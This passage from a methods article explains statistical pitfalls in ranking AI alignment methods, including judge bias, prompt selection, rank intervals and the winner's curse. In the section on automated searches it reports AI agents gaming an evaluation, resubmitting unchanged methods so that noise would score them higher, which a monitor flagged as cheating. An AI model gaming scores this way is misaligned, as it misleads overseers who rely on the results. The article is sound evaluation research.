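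The reversal probably exaggerates the bias, because Balog and colleagues built the sorted ranking from the same human judgments they then used to score it. A second group of people would disagree with the first on many documents, so they would also have given that ranking a lower score.

A cleaner comparison uses two rankers that differ only in their language model. On the 2020 queries, the FLAN-UL2 ranker led the Gemini 1.5 Flash ranker by 0.019 under human judgments, which was not significant. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the judge, the Gemini ranker led by 0.028. Changing the judge therefore moved the gap by 0.047 in favor of the judge's own model. On the 2019 queries, the shift was 0.034. Google developed all the models, so the experiment can't show how a judge from another company would have ranked them.

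Balog and colleagues found no sign that the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, preferred text written by a model. It did not give documents higher relevance scores when Gemini 1.5 Flash had rewritten them. The favoritism seems to come instead from shared criteria for relevance. The counterpart in a safety evaluation would be a judge and a tested system that separate harmful from harmless in the same way.

Such overlaps are easy to find in safety evaluations. In Zhang's comparison of 12 judge prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the judge and one of the six contestants. Any favoritism towards its own answers could affect all 12 prompts, so their agreement can't rule it out. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) uses GPT-5.4-mini to judge 14 models, including GPT-5.5. On English prompts, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from another company, both have perfect scores. The tie gives no sign of favoritism, but it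 would also hide it, because GPT-5.5 couldn't score higher than Claude Opus 4.8 even if the judge favored it.

The calculation with the two rankers also works for alignment methods. The researcher uses the related judge to measure the gap between two methods, measures it again on the same answers with an unrelated judge or people, and subtracts one gap from the other. If the difference is large enough to change the order of the methods, the researcher should not use the related judge to rank them.

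### Leaving out a model family

The team test from search can show whether the choice of prompts has biased a safety ranking. It requires a record of which models' failures led the builder to keep each prompt:

1. Choose a model family, such as all the models fine-tuned from one base model.
2. Remove the prompts that are in the test only because of this family's failures. What remains is the test that would exist if the family had not taken part.
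3. Score all the methods on the remaining prompts, and compare the family's rank and failure rate with those on the full test.
4. Remove the same number of prompts at random, many times, to see how much movement chance alone produces.
5. Repeat the steps for every family that contributed.

In the example with three equally safe methods and independent failures, removing A's own contributions takes away 160 of the 360 prompts and leaves the 200 that B failed. A fails 40 of those, or 20%, the same rate as C. A's failure rate on the full test was 56%, and removing 160 prompts at random would usually leave it between 51% and 60%. A therefore looked much less safe than C on the full test only because its failures helped select the prompts.

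B now fails on all 200 prompts, so the rebuilt test is no use for comparing A and B. It can fairly compare only methods that contributed nothing to it, here A and C, and only if their failures overlap with B's to a similar extent. If A were really twice as likely to fail as C, it would still fail on 40% of the rebuilt test and C on 20%, so the check wouldn't hide a real difference in safety.

Removing a single model instead of its whole family can hide the problem, just as removing a single run did in search. Suppose the builder also used a sibling of A that fails equally often and shares 180 of A's 200 failures. The test then has 376 prompts, of which only 16 were included solely because A failed them. Removing those 16 lowers A's failure rate from 53% to 51%. Removing all the prompts that were included solely because A, its sibling, or both failed them lowers it to 20%.

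A family whose rank doesn't change when it is left out of the selection has passed the same test as the terabyte collection of 2005, but all the contributing families could still share a bias. If every model used in the selection had trouble with role-play and none had trouble with requests in Zulu, the test would contain many role-play prompts and few in Zulu, whichever family the researcher left out. A few hundred prompts from another source, chosen without looking at any model's answers, can reveal this bias if a family's rank on them is clearly different.

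## Reporting the order of several methods

A paper on alignment methods usually ranks more than two of them. Suppose that method A fails on 10% of prompts, B on 14%, and C on 20% instead of 30%. Suppose also that the gap between any two methods has a standard error of 3.4 points on 100 prompts. One set of 100 prompts then ranks A ahead of B 88% of the time, B ahead of C 96% of the time, and A ahead of C more than 99% of the time. It gets the whole order right about 84% of the time.

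### Expected agreement with the true order

The probability of a wrong order is 0.1225 for A and B, 0.0406 for B and C, and 0.0018 for A and C. Their average, $w$, is 0.055, so the expected Kendall's tau between the observed ranking and the true order is $1 - 2w = 0.89$.

Urbano and Marrero, in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation between the Test Collection Results*, tested several versions of this estimate on 30,000 simulated collections based on three years of TREC results. The estimated tau was off by 0.035 on average with 50 topics and by about 0.065 with 10. The estimates tended to be too high, especially with few topics. The best version for small sets of topics took the probabilities from the t distribution, which is slightly wider than the bell curve because the standard error is itself an estimate.

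The likely reason is that the estimate uses the observed gaps in place of the true ones, and chance makes the observed gaps larger on average. In the extreme case, all the methods are equally safe and chance alone determines their order. The estimated probability of a reversal then averages 0.25 per pair, which gives an expected tau of 0.5, so an estimate near 0.5 is no evidence that the methods differ.

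### An unsettled first place

Suppose a paper ranks ten methods, and the order is certain except that either of the top two is equally likely to be the best. On average, 0.5 of the 45 pairs will be in the wrong order, so the expected Kendall's tau is 0.98, even though the paper has only a 50% chance of naming the best method.

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson introduced a version of tau in 2008 that penalizes mistakes near the top more heavily. For each method below first place, it takes the share of the methods ranked above it that belong below it, and then averages these shares. With $m$ methods numbered in their observed order, and $p_{ij}$ for the probability that methods $i$ and $j$ are in the wrong order, the expected value is

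$$E[\tau_{AP}] = 1 - \frac{2}{m-1}\sum_{i=2}^{m}\frac{1}{i-1}\sum_{j<i} p_{ij}$$

If the order of the top two of ten methods is unsettled, this measure is 0.89. If the order of the ninth and tenth is unsettled instead, it is 0.99. Ordinary tau is 0.98 in both cases. For A, B and C, the measure is 0.86, a little below the ordinary tau of 0.89, because the least certain pair is at the top.

Even the weighted version doesn't show how secure first place is. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measure this by resampling a benchmark's tasks and counting how often each model comes first. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software engineering tasks with results for 173 models, two models tied for the lead at 79.2%. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%.

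### Correcting for many comparisons

Significance tests have a related problem, because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of methods. Five methods form ten pairs. If all five are equally safe and a researcher tests every pair at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 29%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and finds more real differences. It compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $0.05/k$, the next smallest with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the gaps measured on the 100 prompts exactly equal the long-run gaps, the p-values are 0.004 for A against C, 0.08 for B against C and 0.25 for A against B. The first is below 0.05/3, but the second is above 0.05/2, so only A and C are significantly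 different. The other two pairs are unresolved, even though the expected tau is 0.89.

Correcting for multiple comparisons raises the number of prompts needed. Detecting the 4-point gap between A and B with 80% power takes about 580 prompts without correction and about 990 with a Bonferroni correction for ten pairs. Researchers who propose one new method can limit this increase by deciding in advance to test it only against the four older ones, which reduces the number of tests from ten to four and the prompts needed to about 830.

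### Rank intervals and tied groups

A list of significant pairs is hard to read when there are many methods. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, convert it into a range of plausible ranks for each method:

1. Test whether each of the other methods is better than this one, using one-sided paired tests at half the chosen significance level with Holm's correction.
2. The best plausible rank is 1 plus the number of methods that are significantly better.
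3. Test in the same way whether each of the others is worse.
4. The worst plausible rank is the total number of methods minus the number that are significantly worse.

In the example, at the 0.05 level, A could be first or second, B could have any rank, and C could be second or third.

The seemingly easier approach of resampling the prompts and recording the range of ranks each method takes fails when methods are tied, because most resamples repeat a lead that arose by chance. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations with ties, the bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals from tests. To reduce the effect of chance leads in the original sample, Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks in each resample than the benchmark contains, about 270 of the 500 on SWE-bench Verified.

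Neuhof and Benjamini's guarantee applies to a method chosen before anyone sees the ranking, so it doesn't cover a reader who looks only at the interval of whichever method won. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) therefore offers two kinds of interval, one for a single model and one that holds for all the models together. The second kind requires correcting across the tests for every pair of models, not just the tests involving one model.

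Some leaderboards also sort models into groups. Xu and colleagues go down the ranking, adding models to a group as long as all of their intervals share at least one rank. On SWE-bench Verified, the top group has 13 models with 80% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals, so the size of a group means little unless the confidence level is given. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, counts a model as tied with the leader if its score is above the lower end of the leader's 95% interval. That rule does not account for the noise in the other model's score or the noise that cancels when two models answer the same items.

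Separate groups can also hide differences that the data support. The intervals of A, B and C all include second place, so the rule of Xu and colleagues would put the three in one group, even though A is significantly better than C. With overlapping groups, a paper can report that the data separate A from C, but not A from B or B from C.

### The best of many tries

The methods in a paper's table are often the survivors of a longer search. Suppose a researcher tries 16 versions of method B, all of which fail on 14% of prompts in the long run, and tests them on the same 100 prompts. The difficulty of the prompts shifts all 16 scores together. What remains is noise specific to each version, with a standard deviation of $3.44/\sqrt{2}$, or 2.4 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard bell curve as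 1.77, so the best version looks better than it is by

$$1.77 \times \frac{3.44}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 4.3 \text{ points}$$

The winning version appears to fail on only 9.7% of prompts, which makes it look as safe as A. The winner's measured failure rate is expected to be too low by 2.5 points with 4 versions and by about 6.4 points with 150. The error is smaller if the versions really differ, because part of the winner's lead is then real. If the true failure rates of the 16 versions also have a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the winner's measured rate is too low by about 3 points.

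Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 items not used for selection. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Scoring the winner again on fresh items corrects this. Luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the best version of B would fail on 14% of the new prompts on average. The baseline should be rescored on the same new items to keep the benefit of pairing. The fresh set also has to be reasonably large. Hu and Tang found that 64 new items removed the average bias from the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

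When no fresh items are available, Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by resampling and subtract it. They checked this on 14 benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The winner's score was off by an average of 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it. The estimated inflation for the leaders of SWE-bench Verified is 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 increases in its top score in 2025 were smaller than that. The correction can overshoot when the true gaps between models are about as large as the noise, so fresh items are better when a researcher can get them.

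### Automated searches for alignment methods

Selection matters more as AI agents take over the search for alignment methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for training methods that reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, the agents proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and saw its score on three to five benchmarks, then repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The score was based on how much of the gap the method closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one.

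Chen and colleagues selected the best method for each failure from roughly 150, and they acknowledge that this biases its score upwards. They first tested these top methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the methods beat the untrained model for all ten failures. They then used this benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so it was no longer an unbiased test of the ones they chose. For a further test they used Petri, a tool in which one model generates scenarios to elicit bad behavior over several turns. They had not used Petri scores to select any method, and the chosen methods still did better than the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length.

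These tests provide good evidence that the methods work, but less evidence that the winners are better than the runners-up. For two of the failures, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from different parts of the ranking, where lower scores are safer:

| Place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
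| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The ranking separated bad methods from decent ones, but a mid-ranked method did about as well as the top-ranked one. With 100 audits per method, the deception scores of those two have margins of error of about 0.6 points, so their order is uncertain.

Testing on fresh items from the same benchmark would not have been enough. In one experiment, the agents saw scores from only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in its data. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second one, and it made the model worse on a third. The method had solved the first benchmark's version of the problem. The 71% was probably not just luck with the items, because the agents never saw the test examples.

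The agents also exploited noise deliberately. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three of its ranking.

Selection also complicates the comparison between the agents and human researchers. Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed methods but could not revise them after seeing a score. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 82% of the gap, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. This compares the agents' maximum with the researchers' mean, and the agents' method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Repeated searches closed 85% on average, so the result is repeatable, but the score from each search is also the maximum of a long search.

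### Gains that did not add up

A ranking can be statistically sound and still mislead if the strongest competitors are missing. *Improvements that don't add up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected a decade of published results on TREC collections. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, many statistically significant, yet there was little evidence that search technology had improved. The baselines were generally weak, often scoring below the median of the systems that had originally taken part in TREC.

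*Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper by Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, describes the survey in more detail. The survey covered 108 papers from 1998 to 2008, which used 83 different test collections because researchers kept combining and subdividing the original ones. With so many collections in use, it was hard to notice that scores were not rising. On the collection from the seventh TREC, Terrier, a search system that anyone could download, beat all but four of the results published after its release in 2005.

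In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines*, Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues (2016) argue that readers have taken this too far. Many of the surveyed experiments used only short versions of the topics, while the best TREC scores often came from systems that used the full text. Among results for short topics, researchers had beaten the best TREC score more than once on every collection. But Kharazmi and colleagues also confirmed the problem with weak baselines. They applied six techniques for making search results more varied to 71 TREC runs, and found that a significant gain over a weak run, or even over several, did not reliably predict a gain over a strong one. Some techniques made strong runs worse.

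The gains from two alignment methods may not add up, because both may fix the same failures. Suppose an untrained model fails on 30 of 100 prompts and a new technique fixes 10 of those failures. If method A already fixes 9 of the 10, adding the technique to A fixes only one more. A paper that compares the technique only with the untrained model would still report a gain of 10 percentage points. The comparison should also include the strongest existing method, tuned as much as the new one, and a combination of the two.

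### What a report should state

A reader needs the following to judge a ranking of alignment methods:

- the prompts, users and models that the claim covers, and whether it ranks methods or only the trained models
- the number of items and their source, how many are variants of one another, when the researcher set any exclusion rules, and which models' failures influenced the selection
- the raters or judge models, the exact judge prompt, and error rates against human labels for each method separately
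- the number of training runs per method, the score of every run, and the number of answers per prompt
- the prompt template, temperature, scaffold and number of tries, and whether the order changed under other reasonable choices
- the gap between each pair of methods with its confidence interval, the number of items on which only one of the two failed, and the correction for multiple comparisons
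- a rank interval for each method and the evidence that the first-placed method is really the best
- how many methods, settings and checkpoints the researcher tried, and the winner's score on items that played no part in choosing it
- the strongest earlier method, rerun on the same items in the same setup instead of copied from another paper
- a file with the score for every item, rater and training run, so that other people can recompute the order
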